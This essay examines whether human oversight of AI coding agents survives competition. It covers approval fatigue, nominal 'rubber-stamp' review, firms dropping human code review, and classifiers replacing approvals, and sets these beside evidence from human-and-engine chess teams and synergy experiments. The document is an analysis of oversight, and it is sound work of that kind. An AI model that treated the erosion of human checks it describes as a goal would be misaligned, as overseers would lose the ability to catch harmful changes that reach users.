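# Whether human oversight of coding agents persists or collapses under competition

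## The question, and the terms it needs

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, running commands and editing files itself. Human oversight of a coding agent is a person's ability to direct, inspect, correct or stop that work. Checking an agent's code resembles the checks programmers have long done on one another's code, but agents write faster than people read. Every hour of reading costs money and delays the release, and a competitor may choose to skip it. It is therefore uncertain at what point a person stops improving what the agents produce, and whether firms will keep a working human check once they can save money by dropping it.

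In March 2026 the engineer Rémy Duthu published a personal rule of running no more than two coding agents at once, saying that a third was more than one person could follow. By June, Duthu had dropped the rule and was giving each task its own agent, sometimes running a dozen at a time. Duthu wrote in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (2026), on the blog of the software company Mergify, that the slow part of the job had moved from writing code to reviewing it. The developer Simon Willison had also identified review as the limit eight months earlier, in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025).

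Suppose the dozen agents finish a dozen changes by noon. Reading them all carefully would take the afternoon, while accepting them unread would take a few minutes. A rival may already have chosen the faster option. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 changes in five months. Agents wrote every line and did nearly all the reviewing. People on the team may read a change before it is merged, but they are not required to. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". If customers cannot tell the developer's product from the rival's, the market does not reward the afternoon spent reading, though the reading may still have been worthwhile.

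### From instruction to merged change

A coding agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus defines the agent as such a model running in a loop, calling tools to read and write files, execute commands and run tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The loop separates an agent from a tool that only suggests the next few lines of code. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, an agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent uses each result to decide its next step, and one task can take dozens of steps.

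The finished work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, submitted for approval. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as a proposal to merge one branch (a separate line of work on the code) into another, with a place for colleagues to discuss the change first. An agent can do all the preparation. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, can take an assigned task, study the code, draft a plan, edit a branch inside a temporary computing environment, run the tests there and open the pull request, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Once a person or a program merges the request, the change joins the main code, and many firms' systems then release it to users automatically.

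Code review, the inspection of a proposed change, takes place between the request and the merge. At Google, someone other than the author looks at essentially every change before it enters the codebase. Monperrus traces the practice to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on inspections at IBM, which ran through formal stages from planning to follow-up. Over the following decades, teams reduced it to one or two colleagues commenting on a small change when it suits them. Teams review code to find defects, and also to keep the style consistent, teach newcomers and let everyone know what is changing.

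Review is the best-known point at which a person can oversee a coding agent, but there are four others. First, someone sets the task by deciding what the agent should do, what it may touch and what would count as done. Second, a person can reject the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent explores the code and proposes an approach without editing any source files. Third, a person can permit or refuse individual actions during the run. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In looser modes it asks less often, or an automated classifier blocks the actions it rates as risky and allows the rest. Fourth, a person can stop the run at any moment by pressing a key.

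Stopping an agent helps less when its actions can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit. Anthropic warns that this doesn't work for actions on remote systems such as databases and live deployments. A developer who notices a mangled file an hour late has lost an hour, but noticing an hour late that the agent has deleted customer records from a live database may not help at all.

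The rules for code review are changing. Where a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot provide one of them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that another reviewer must approve the change, and for a long time that reviewer had to be a person. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen parts of the code. But a project that requires only one approval and turns the setting on can merge a change that no second person has read.

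### Output value and check value

A person who reads an agent's work may be improving it or preventing harm. The human's output value is how much better the work is than what the agent would produce alone, minus the cost of the person's time and the delay. The human's check value is the harm the person prevents by catching or stopping bad actions, including harm to outsiders.

An example with invented figures shows how far apart the two can lie. A firm's agents write changes to a billing system. A developer reads each change, which costs the firm $25 in wages and delay, and makes small improvements worth $25 on average. Her output value is zero. Now add that one change in 2,000 would expose customers' records, that each exposure does $1 million of harm, and that she would catch half of the dangerous changes. Her check value is then

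1/2,000 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $250 per change.

The firm may receive little of that $250. If it bears only $100,000 of each million, its share is $25 per change and the other $225 goes to its customers. If the agents improve until her edits add nothing, reading a change will cost the firm $25 and save it $25. It will then have no reason to prefer reading, and any pressure from a faster rival will push it toward stopping. Its customers would then lose $225 of protection on every change.

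She would also have little to show for her vigilance. In this example she catches one dangerous change for every 4,000 changes she reviews. Lopopolo's team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. If she reviewed at that rate, she would average more than four working years between catches. In most quarters, her manager would see that she had prevented nothing serious.

The check value depends heavily on what the code does. The OpenAI product was an internal beta used mostly by the company's own staff, so most of its failures would have affected colleagues, and the team could fix them quickly. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to its customers' computer systems, went further than OpenAI. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out its AI team's rule that people must not review code at all. A subtle error in that code could let an intruder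 into a customer's systems. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary on StrongDM's method, considers who would be liable for such a failure when no person ever saw the faulty code, and finds no settled answer in existing law. Ease of correction is a fair argument for skipping review where mistakes can be corrected, but a much weaker one when a mistake could lead to a break-in.

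Check value also depends on what other checks are running. If a second agent reviews the first agent's work and catches most of the dangerous changes, the person's check value is limited to catching the ones it misses. Some value may remain because two agents built on similar models may share blind spots. The Stanford commentary raises this worry about StrongDM's tests.

### What a working check requires

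A person in the right place can still be unable to do the job. Meaningful oversight, as the term is used here, is oversight by someone with enough knowledge, visibility, control and time to change the outcome. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026 and that draws partly on fieldwork in a laboratory, break it into four requirements:

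- Knowledge: the person understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as the final result.
- Control: the person can direct the work, for instance by restricting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
- Timely intervention: the person can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before errors compound.

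The fourth depends on the other three. A pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh find that builders of agents tend to provide controls but neglect users' understanding of the agent, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

A complete log does not amount to observation either. Passi and Singh recount a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record ran to 7,230 words. The record was complete, but using it to check the answer to one factual question meant reading a text as long as a research paper.

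Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when it looks like supervision but provides no means to act. A developer who approves a dozen unread changes in ten minutes is providing nominal oversight. She may have the expertise to judge the changes and full authority to refuse them, but she has not observed the work, and by the time she learns what was in it, it is too late to intervene. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same distinction for rule-makers, recommending that oversight provisions require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not merely a reviewer's presence.

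A nominal reviewer still serves one purpose, which is to take the blame. Passi and Singh call people in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, these people absorb the responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent. Better agents can make this position worse, because a supervisor grows complacent when the agent is nearly always right, and the rare failure becomes harder to notice.

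### Two forms of collapse

Oversight can collapse through the removal of the person, or with the person still in place and approving everything.

StrongDM has openly removed human review of code by making a rule against it. People there still write specifications and describe the situations the software must handle, then let agents build and test until the results are satisfactory. Buyers can at least learn that nobody read the code, because the company has published this.

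The second form is harder to see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to act. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Some of that gap must come from plans being more open to argument than commands. The gap is also consistent with people scrutinising a few large decisions and approving hundreds of small ones with little scrutiny.

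In August 2026 Anthropic responded by starting to make the classifier the default, in place of asking people to approve each action. In its tests, the classifier had blocked more dangerous commands than people did. So at this one step, the second form of collapse was the reason for the first. Those tests call for some caution because Anthropic sells the agent and gains when it runs uninterrupted, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

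Monperrus similarly argues that requiring a human to review agent-written code adds delay without adding assurance, because reviewers approve code when it looks right, the tests pass and scrutinizing it takes too much effort. Monperrus proposes that agents do the routine reviewing and people review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The engineer Addy Osmani, in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), puts more emphasis on the work that remains for people. They shift toward deciding what the product is for and how good it must be, and they still read code where automated checks are weakest.

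A firm's oversight has moved rather than collapsed if someone, at any of the five points, still meets the four requirements. A team that abolishes permission prompts still has oversight if it argues over every plan and reads the risky changes. Oversight has collapsed on a team whose compulsory reviewer approves everything, even though that team's records look better, because a pull request shows the same approval whether it was given after an hour's reading or after three seconds.

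### Why chess and span of control

People who argue about where this is heading usually draw on one of two older bodies of evidence, the first of which is chess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described software engineering as being in its "centaur phase", according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026). A centaur is a team of a person and a computer in which the person makes the final decision, and calling this a phase suggests that it will end. People use chess for comparison because every game has a clear result and because the machines went from weaker than the best people to much stronger, so researchers can study what the person added as the machines improved. Chess provides evidence about output value but almost none about check value, because a blunder harms nobody outside the game.

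The other is research on span of control, the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one person supervises. Duthu's original limit of two agents came from comparing the developer to a manager with too many reports. A supervisor's attention is limited, so each added agent leaves less time to observe any one of them. This research bears on check value more directly than chess does, because a supervisor who has lost track of what an agent is doing will not stop a bad action in time.

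## Human-and-computer chess teams, 1998 to 2026

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and could consult the chess engine Fritz 5. In two of the games they could also search a database of past play. Kasparov had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before. In an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov (2010) recalled wondering what would happen if a person and a machine played as partners, and hoping for the highest level of chess ever played.

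The match ended 3–3, whereas Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Six games prove little, but a smaller gap makes sense because Kasparov calculated better than Topalov, and that advantage shrank once Fritz was calculating for both of them. The León match does not show whether either man with Fritz was stronger than Fritz alone, because the program did not play a match by itself.

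### The freestyle tournaments, 2005 to 2008

Human-and-computer teams, or centaurs, first played unaided engines in large numbers in 2005. Over the next three years the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS events. Entrants could use any computers and human advisers, and in the first six events they could also let an engine play automatically.

Two amateurs from New England, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament under the name ZackS. A player with a chess rating 100 points above an opponent's should score about 64%, and grandmasters usually have ratings above 2,500. Cramton's American rating was 1685 and Stephen's was 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Yet with three computers they beat teams of strong grandmasters. While the pair were still anonymous, spectators assumed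 that a grandmaster was helping them, and one rumour was that it was Kasparov. Computers playing without human help did badly. Two entries running Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, failed to qualify for the knockout stage. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that a grandmaster with a lesser computer "completely outclassed" the one machine that did qualify.

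Kasparov concluded from this tournament, in a 2010 essay, that a weak player with a machine and a good process was superior to a strong machine alone, and also to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. People have quoted this conclusion ever since, but one tournament is limited evidence for it. ZackS missed the final of the second event, and by July 2007, after 65 rated games, the team ranked 33rd on the freestyle rating list.

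Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who helped to run the human-and-computer tournaments and also played in them, listed the traits of the first seven champions in *Freestyle* (2008). All seven had strong hardware, good opening books (stored files of prepared first moves) and advanced knowledge of engines, but only three had a grandmaster or international master on the team. This suggests that skill with engines mattered more than a chess title, although the list covers only winners, and some of the losers may have had the same advantages.

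An engine playing without human help had its first big success in March 2006, in the main stage of the second tournament. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, let the engine Rybka choose every move on an ordinary desktop processor, and it finished first of 146 entrants with 7.5 points out of 8. Nickel (2006) reports in *Freestyle tournament* that the field included nearly 100 centaurs and 24 entrants who left their engines alone. Four of the eight finalists were pure engines, so about one engine in six reached the final, compared with about one centaur in twenty-five.

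The clock may explain much of this. Each side had 45 minutes plus five seconds a move, and a centaur might spend eight hours in a day at the screen without a break. Some gave up and let their engines play automatically. The organisers raised the limit to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move for the third tournament. Nickel (2006) reported in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* that about 30 engines entered alone and none reached the final. Three got as far as the tie-breaks, and he thought a different outcome was equally possible, so the fall from four finalists to none overstates the change. Even so, a person who can improve on an engine's play in an hour may well be unable to do so in 45 minutes.

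A centaur may not have won the second final. The champion, Zorchamp, was Hydra playing under another name on 64 processors. Nickel's preview of the final grouped Hydra with the engine players, and the count of four pure engines is correct only if it includes Zorchamp. Three months later, though, he listed "Zorchamp (with Hydra)" separately from the stand-alone engines. In 2008 he credited Zorchamp with experience of correspondence chess, which describes a person. Zorchamp evidently had a human owner, and Hydra evidently chose most of the moves. It is unclear whether the owner overruled Hydra during the final, so the result should not count as a clear win for either centaurs or engines.

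The sixth tournament, in June 2007, shows how a person could still beat a much more powerful machine. Mission Control, a Rybka engine on 32 processors, dominated the main stage and then came sixth of ten in the final. In the first round it met Flyingfatman, a centaur team, which steered the game into a sharp opening and, on move 24, played a quiet bishop move that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. Engines search only a limited number of moves ahead, and the sacrifice was beyond Mission Control's limit. The engine found it two or three moves later, when its position was already lost.

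The same final also provides evidence in the other direction. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the international master Dennis Breder tied for second place while playing only two of his nine games as a centaur. Varkey's engine ranked first on that month's rating list, narrowly ahead of the winning team, although its rating was based on only 15 games.

Starting with the seventh event, the organisers required everyone to enter moves by hand because automatic play kept crashing. An entrant could still copy every move from an engine, so the results of the last two tournaments do not distinguish human-and-computer teams from engines playing alone.

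### Regan's study of the moves

Tournament results are noisy and depend partly on the opponent, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, judged the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 reworking of a 2010 study, covers 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments. It compares them with almost as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Half of the computer performances came from international championships and half from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. A newer engine, Stockfish 4, analysed every position.

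Regan used two main measures. Move-matching is the percentage of a player's moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice. Average error is the average value a player loses per move, measured in pawns, according to Stockfish's evaluations. For example, if Stockfish evaluates three possible moves at +0.30, +0.28 and −1.70, choosing the second loses 0.02 pawns and choosing the third loses 2 pawns. Move-matching counts both choices equally as failures, so only average error shows the difference. Regan also calculated a scaled version of the error, because players give up more raw value in positions where one side is already ahead.

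Freestyle teams had eight of the top 10 move-matching performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If teams and computers had been equally good at move-matching, the teams would have taken about 25 of the top 50. On both versions of average error, the teams took slightly less than an even share of the top places, mainly because of the CEGT engines. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players usually had 60 or 90 minutes for a game plus a few seconds a move.

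Teams matched Stockfish's moves much more often yet lost as much value. One plausible reason is that a person who consults several engines tends to choose the move most of them prefer. This raises agreement with any strong engine but barely reduces error when the alternatives are nearly as good. Teams may also have steered for complicated positions, where everyone's errors are larger. Under either explanation, average error is a better guide to strength than agreement with Stockfish, and it shows no clear benefit from the human.

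Regan's first version used Rybka 3 as the judge. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so he worried that a high match rate could partly have reflected the similarity between versions. He later used Stockfish 4, which came out in August 2013; only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed when the freestyle tournaments took place. The comparisons that include computers of all years are biased against the teams, because they include engines up to five years newer than anything a PAL/CSS team could use. In those comparisons, the teams still led in move-matching and were near parity on error. Stockfish also rarely analyzed a move for more than 20 seconds, far less time than the players had. Regan argues that its analysis can still support comparisons, just as a net can be used to compare how many particles are in two bodies of water even if most of them slip through.

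The economist Tyler Cowen drew on this work for his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, which used freestyle chess as a model for working with machines. By the end of that year, Cowen and others found it increasingly hard to see any major advantage for human-and-computer teams over computers alone, and doubted that any remaining advantage would last long.

### The 2014 and 2017 tournaments

The best direct comparison came a few months later. The Freestyle Battle 2014, on the InfinityChess server, brought together 30 invited players, who each played all the others at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they could choose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play unaided. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unaided engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for a score of 53.5 points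 to 42.5. Popular accounts have misreported those totals as 53 wins to 42, which makes the lead look far more solid than it was.

The centaurs scored 53.5 out of 96, or 55.7%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time. The centaurs also had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with an even split of colours they would have scored a little over 54%.

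The centaurs' lead also depended on which engine they faced. Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, played 30 of the games and broke even with the centaurs, winning four, losing four and drawing 22. The centaurs scored 58% against all the other engines. Cryptic's software was different too, so the results don't show how much of the gap its extra processors closed. Still, a wealthy owner could apparently buy about as much strength as a skilled operator added.

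Intagrand, a centaur team, won the tournament, which ended in April, with 20.5 points, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala of the Philippines came second with 19.5. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes him as playing alone, on rented machines, against Intagrand's team of four.

In 2017, an engine named Zor won InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. The prize fund was again $20,000, so the humans had reason to try. Kasparov said that year that he still expected a centaur with the right operator to beat the strongest computer. One tournament can't prove him wrong, because luck affects who wins. But between 2014 and 2017, the centaurs went from a small and statistically doubtful lead to no visible lead.

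### Correspondence chess

Freestyle players had an hour or two for a whole game, while correspondence players have days for each move. If only a lack of time held the human back, the human contribution should be easiest to find in correspondence chess. For decades, one strong player could finish far ahead of another. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. The American Jon Edwards had nine more wins than losses in an invitational event as late as 1996, when engines were still too weak to matter much.

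Edwards won the 32nd world championship in October 2022 with two wins and fourteen draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Three other players had the same score, and he took the title on a tie-break of 68.25 to 68. The final had 17 wins in 136 games, but 13 of them were against Steffen Bock of Germany, who drew his other three games. The other 16 finalists played 120 games among themselves, and all but four were drawn.

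No one won a game through play in the next world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and ended with 126 draws and ten wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), written for the International Correspondence Chess Federation, reports that all ten wins followed the sudden death of one finalist, the former world champion Dronov. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew every game, including the one against Dronov, and so did not share it.

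The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players because the federation could not find 17 qualified players who were willing to take part. By late August 2026 they had finished 54% of their games. All of those games were draws, which Tani (2026) called unfortunate in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

### What the person contributed

Strong centaurs contributed most visibly by choosing the opening, and rarely tried to out-calculate the engine. Of the centaurs' 24 wins over engines in the first 18 rounds of the 2014 tournament, 20 came with White, which has more control over the direction of the game. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. In correspondence play, Edwards looked for fixed pawn structures that left room for long manoeuvring and avoided forcing lines in which an opponent's engine could find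 a draw.

A person could also direct the engine's search. Edwards's 2017 win over the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov depended on a bishop move that engines had rejected for days at a time because it seemed to lose a knight. When Edwards played the line four moves forward and started the engine from there, it evaluated the position as winning for White. "The computer becomes a tool to test such ideas, rather than the finder", Edwards writes in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023).

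Operators could miss these chances as well. In one 2014 game, Erdogan Günes needed a queen check to win, but his engines rated the position as level and he trusted that rating. His opponent, while waiting, had seen the danger on his own screen. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to prefer the check even slightly. Stockfish took three minutes, or about half a minute if someone first entered the next few moves by hand.

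The human could also choose between engines. In 2014 players typically used Stockfish for depth of calculation, Houdini for balanced positional judgment and Komodo for endgames. When the programs disagreed, or rated several moves as equal, a person decided. This was perhaps the easiest remaining human role to justify, since the person only had to know when each engine was reliable and did not have to understand chess better than an engine. By 2024, however, Cowen was writing that programs now make this choice too, and researchers have built simulated chess teams in which a program chooses between engines.

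Edwards maintains that the human still contributes long-range planning. His longest game in the 32nd final lasted 119 moves, against Sergey Osipov. For much of it the engine rated a dozen or more moves as equal, even after running for five days, while Edwards worked through a plan to force one black pawn up the board. He supplied a plan that the engine lacked, but the game ended in a draw.

### What the draws can prove

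People often cite the run of draws as proof that humans have become useless in chess, or worse than useless. *Gwern about centaurs*, a forum post (avturchin, 2018), attributes to the writer Gwern Branwen a strong version of this view, in which no useful pairing of person and machine will last more than ten years because humans will soon be only a liability.

A simple argument against calling the human a "liability" is that a centaur can always play the engine's move. Compared with the engine alone, the team gains from the person's good overrides and loses from bad overrides, slips and delay. If the person never overrides the engine, only slips and delay can make the team weaker. The team can play much worse than the engine only if the person repeatedly overrules it without good reason or operates it clumsily.

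Teams lost some games through input errors and delay. *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) records that Campolungo, a correspondence player, released the mouse on the wrong square on move 17 of his first game in the final, which turned an equal position into a lost one. He made the same mistake three rounds later. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists several freestyle games with input errors, including one in which a player moved a knight to a square meant for a pawn. Delay is a disadvantage because an unaided engine plays its opening-book moves at once, accumulates the seconds added to its clock, and calculates throughout its opponent's turns. These losses matter in an hour-long game but should be close to zero when players have days per move, because a careful player can check each entry twice.

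The draws cannot directly measure the person's contribution. The championship finals contain no declared unaided engines, so every game is between two people with computers. If both people add the same amount, they will draw just as often as if neither added anything. Most specialists also believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If an engine alone can already hold that draw, a person could improve every tenth move without changing the score.

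The finals show that differences between the finalists in talent, patience and spending on hardware no longer decide games. The 33rd final had 126 draws, and roughly 57 games have finished so far in the 34th. Nobody won any of these games by better play. If such wins were more common than about one game in 60, at least one would very probably have occurred. The true limit may be a little higher than one in 60, because easy draws finish early and the games still running are the most likely to produce a winner.

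Edwards reasonably objects to the conclusion that a laptop could do as well. He calls it a fantasy and challenges those who believe it to prove it. He attributes the draws to finalists who have all mastered the use of engines and put in enormous amounts of time. Entering an unaided engine in a championship cycle, on hardware as good as the finalists', would test this. If it also drew every game, that would suggest the finalists' hours of work had no visible effect on the results.

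Even that test would be limited by draws. Organisers of engine tournaments avoid this problem by starting games from lopsided positions, so that one side has a real chance to win. A contest of that kind between centaurs and engines could show whether people still improve the moves. Until someone runs one, the draws support only the conclusion that people no longer add a measurable advantage to the score, not that they do harm. The best evidence of harm is the 2017 tournament, but that was a single event, and centaurs still had to enter their moves while the clock ran.

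### How long the centaur period lasted

The estimate of how long a person can improve on a stronger engine depends on when the period starts as much as on when it ends. The first centaur event was held in León in 1998, but engines on ordinary hardware were not yet clearly better than the best people, and Kasparov tied two serious matches with such programs in 2003. The fairer starting point is 2005, which is also when human-and-computer teams began to play against unaided engines.

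| The period ends when... | Date | Years from 1998 | Years from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unaided engine first wins a stage of a major freestyle tournament | 2006 | 8 | 1 |
| centaurs no longer score better than unaided engines | between 2014 and 2017 | 16 to 19 | 9 to 12 |
| correspondence finalists no longer beat one another by better play | about 2022 | 24 | 17 |

The 2006 date is too early to be useful, since centaurs took most of the titles that followed. The 2022 date reflects how the best operators compare with one another more than how a centaur compares with an engine. The range of 9 to 12 years from 2005 comes closest to measuring the person's output value, and Branwen's ten years falls inside it. But the range depends heavily on two tournaments, and the 2014 lead may have been luck, in which case the period could have ended some years earlier.

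The centaurs' advantage had also become small well before it disappeared. Regan's error figures put freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 roughly level with the engines of the same period, and in 2014 the centaurs would have been about 30 rating points ahead if each side had played White equally often. By the time a centaur lost a championship, most of the human's value would already have gone.

People still play. Entries for the preliminary rounds rose by almost 23% in 2026, although the federation has postponed the 35th world final until 2027 and is still unsure it can find 17 qualified players who want to take part.

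## Experiments on when a weaker partner still improves a team

A team shows synergy when it does better than its best member would alone. Chess centaurs had lost any visible synergy by 2017, but tournaments rarely show how the person or the machine would have scored alone. Experiments can measure the person, the machine and the team on the same tasks. They help explain how a weaker partner can still improve a stronger one's results, and why this gets harder as the skill gap widens.

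### The condition for synergy

The weaker member must be right in some cases where the stronger one is wrong, and someone must be able to tell which cases those are.

Take an invented example in which a machine and a person answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 90 right and the person gets 70 right, including 4 of the 10 that the machine gets wrong. They disagree on 28 questions, and the machine is right on 24 of those. A perfect judge of their disagreements would score 94. If the team uses the machine's answer except where the person overrides it, then

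team's score = machine's score + correct overrides − mistaken overrides.

The team beats the machine only if more than half of her overrides are correct. This is hard because she is right in only one of every seven disagreements. If she always insisted on her own answer, the team would score 70.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that the same rule holds whenever the machine is more accurate than the person and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree. In such teams, synergy exists exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

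A better machine makes this harder because it leaves fewer errors to correct, and because a person whose accuracy stays the same will be wrong in a larger share of the disagreements. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a related limit for teams that follow whichever member is more confident. These teams can show synergy only if the correlation between their members' errors is below a threshold, and if the members are almost always right, their errors must be almost uncorrelated. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result by modelling what each side knows. The machine must be good enough that the benefit of its advice outweighs the harm from people misusing it, but not so good that the team would do better without the person. This range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the machine's.

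### A simulated centaur

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested how well a chess team can choose between its members' suggested moves. Maia, a program trained only on human games, took the place of the person. It plays at the level of a strong amateur (rated 1900). Its partner was Leela, a neural network trained only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead, and each proposed the move its network ranked highest.

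If the two agreed, the team played that move. If they disagreed, a "manager", usually a third program, chose between the two proposals and could not play anything else. The team's opponent was the engine Stockfish. Each team played 1,000 games, starting from 500 opening positions and playing each one as both White and Black. Its score was

(wins + ½ × draws) ÷ games played,

so a team that won 400 games, drew 200 and lost 400 would score 0.50. A manager achieved synergy if its team outscored the better member playing alone against the same opponent.

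In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were nearly equal:

| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing two styles was not enough by itself.

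The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish that rated both proposals and picked the one it rated higher. Searching more deeply made it a much stronger player, which would have scored 0.94 playing by itself, but raised the team's score by only about 0.02. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". The expert rates a move as if it were going to play the rest of the game itself, so it can pick a move that wins only if followed by perfect play, which Maia and Leela can't manage.

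The trained manager's team beat the expert's, although the manager started with no knowledge of chess. For each disagreement in its practice games, the researchers played the game out from Maia's move and again from Leela's, and used the results to train the next version of the manager. The manager's input was the board without the proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner to rely on in each position.

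The manager could learn when to trust each partner, but the researchers could not reduce its choices to a simple rule. Features such as the number of pieces left and the freedom of each king differed only slightly between positions where the manager preferred Maia and those where it preferred Leela. A linear model trained on these features chose the same partner every time.

The oracle played out both proposals against a copy of the opponent and picked the move that led to the better result. No manager could do this in a real game, because it requires knowing the opponent's replies in advance. The oracle's score of 0.80 shows how much a team could gain by choosing better between the same proposals, but not that all of this gain came from Maia's human style. Any second player who proposed different moves, including another engine, would also have given the oracle more to choose from.

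Shoresh and Loewenstein then made the partners unequal. They left Maia unchanged, paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone still scored about 0.5. Both managers still achieved synergy at the smallest gap, where the expert now did better than the trained manager, but neither achieved it at the two larger gaps. The oracle still gained considerably while rarely choosing Maia's move. Maia could still contribute a few very important decisions, but neither realistic manager could identify enough of them.

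A simulation with a model in place of a person can't show how much a real person would add. Maia matches human moves only a little more than half the time. Real centaurs also chose openings, directed their engines' searches and suggested moves, all of which this set-up excluded, but Maia never got tired or dropped a piece on the wrong square. Leela without search is also much weaker than the engines that centaurs used, and each trained manager learned to handle only one pair of partners and one opponent. The experiment therefore can't show how much weaker than an engine a person can be and still help. It does show that a weaker partner can still have something useful to offer after the available ways of finding it have stopped working.

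### Chess skill and centaur skill

The best chess players need not make the best centaurs if choosing between suggestions is a different skill from making good ones. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this using records up to 2017 of 112 players who competed both with and without engines. In 4,929 ordinary games, a player rated one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a slight effect on avoiding losses.

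Players whose earlier centaur results were one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win, and this skill was unrelated to their ordinary chess rating. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments in their sample. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, which is modest for a tournament winner.

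Strong players gradually left centaur chess, which could have distorted the comparison. The average rating in centaur events fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. But Krakowski and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only data from 2005 to 2008, before most of that decline. A more serious limit is that the centaurs in these games played each other, so the results show which people were better at working with an engine, but not whether even the best of them improved on an engine playing alone. Some of the lasting advantage may also have come from better hardware, which an engine's rating would not fully capture.

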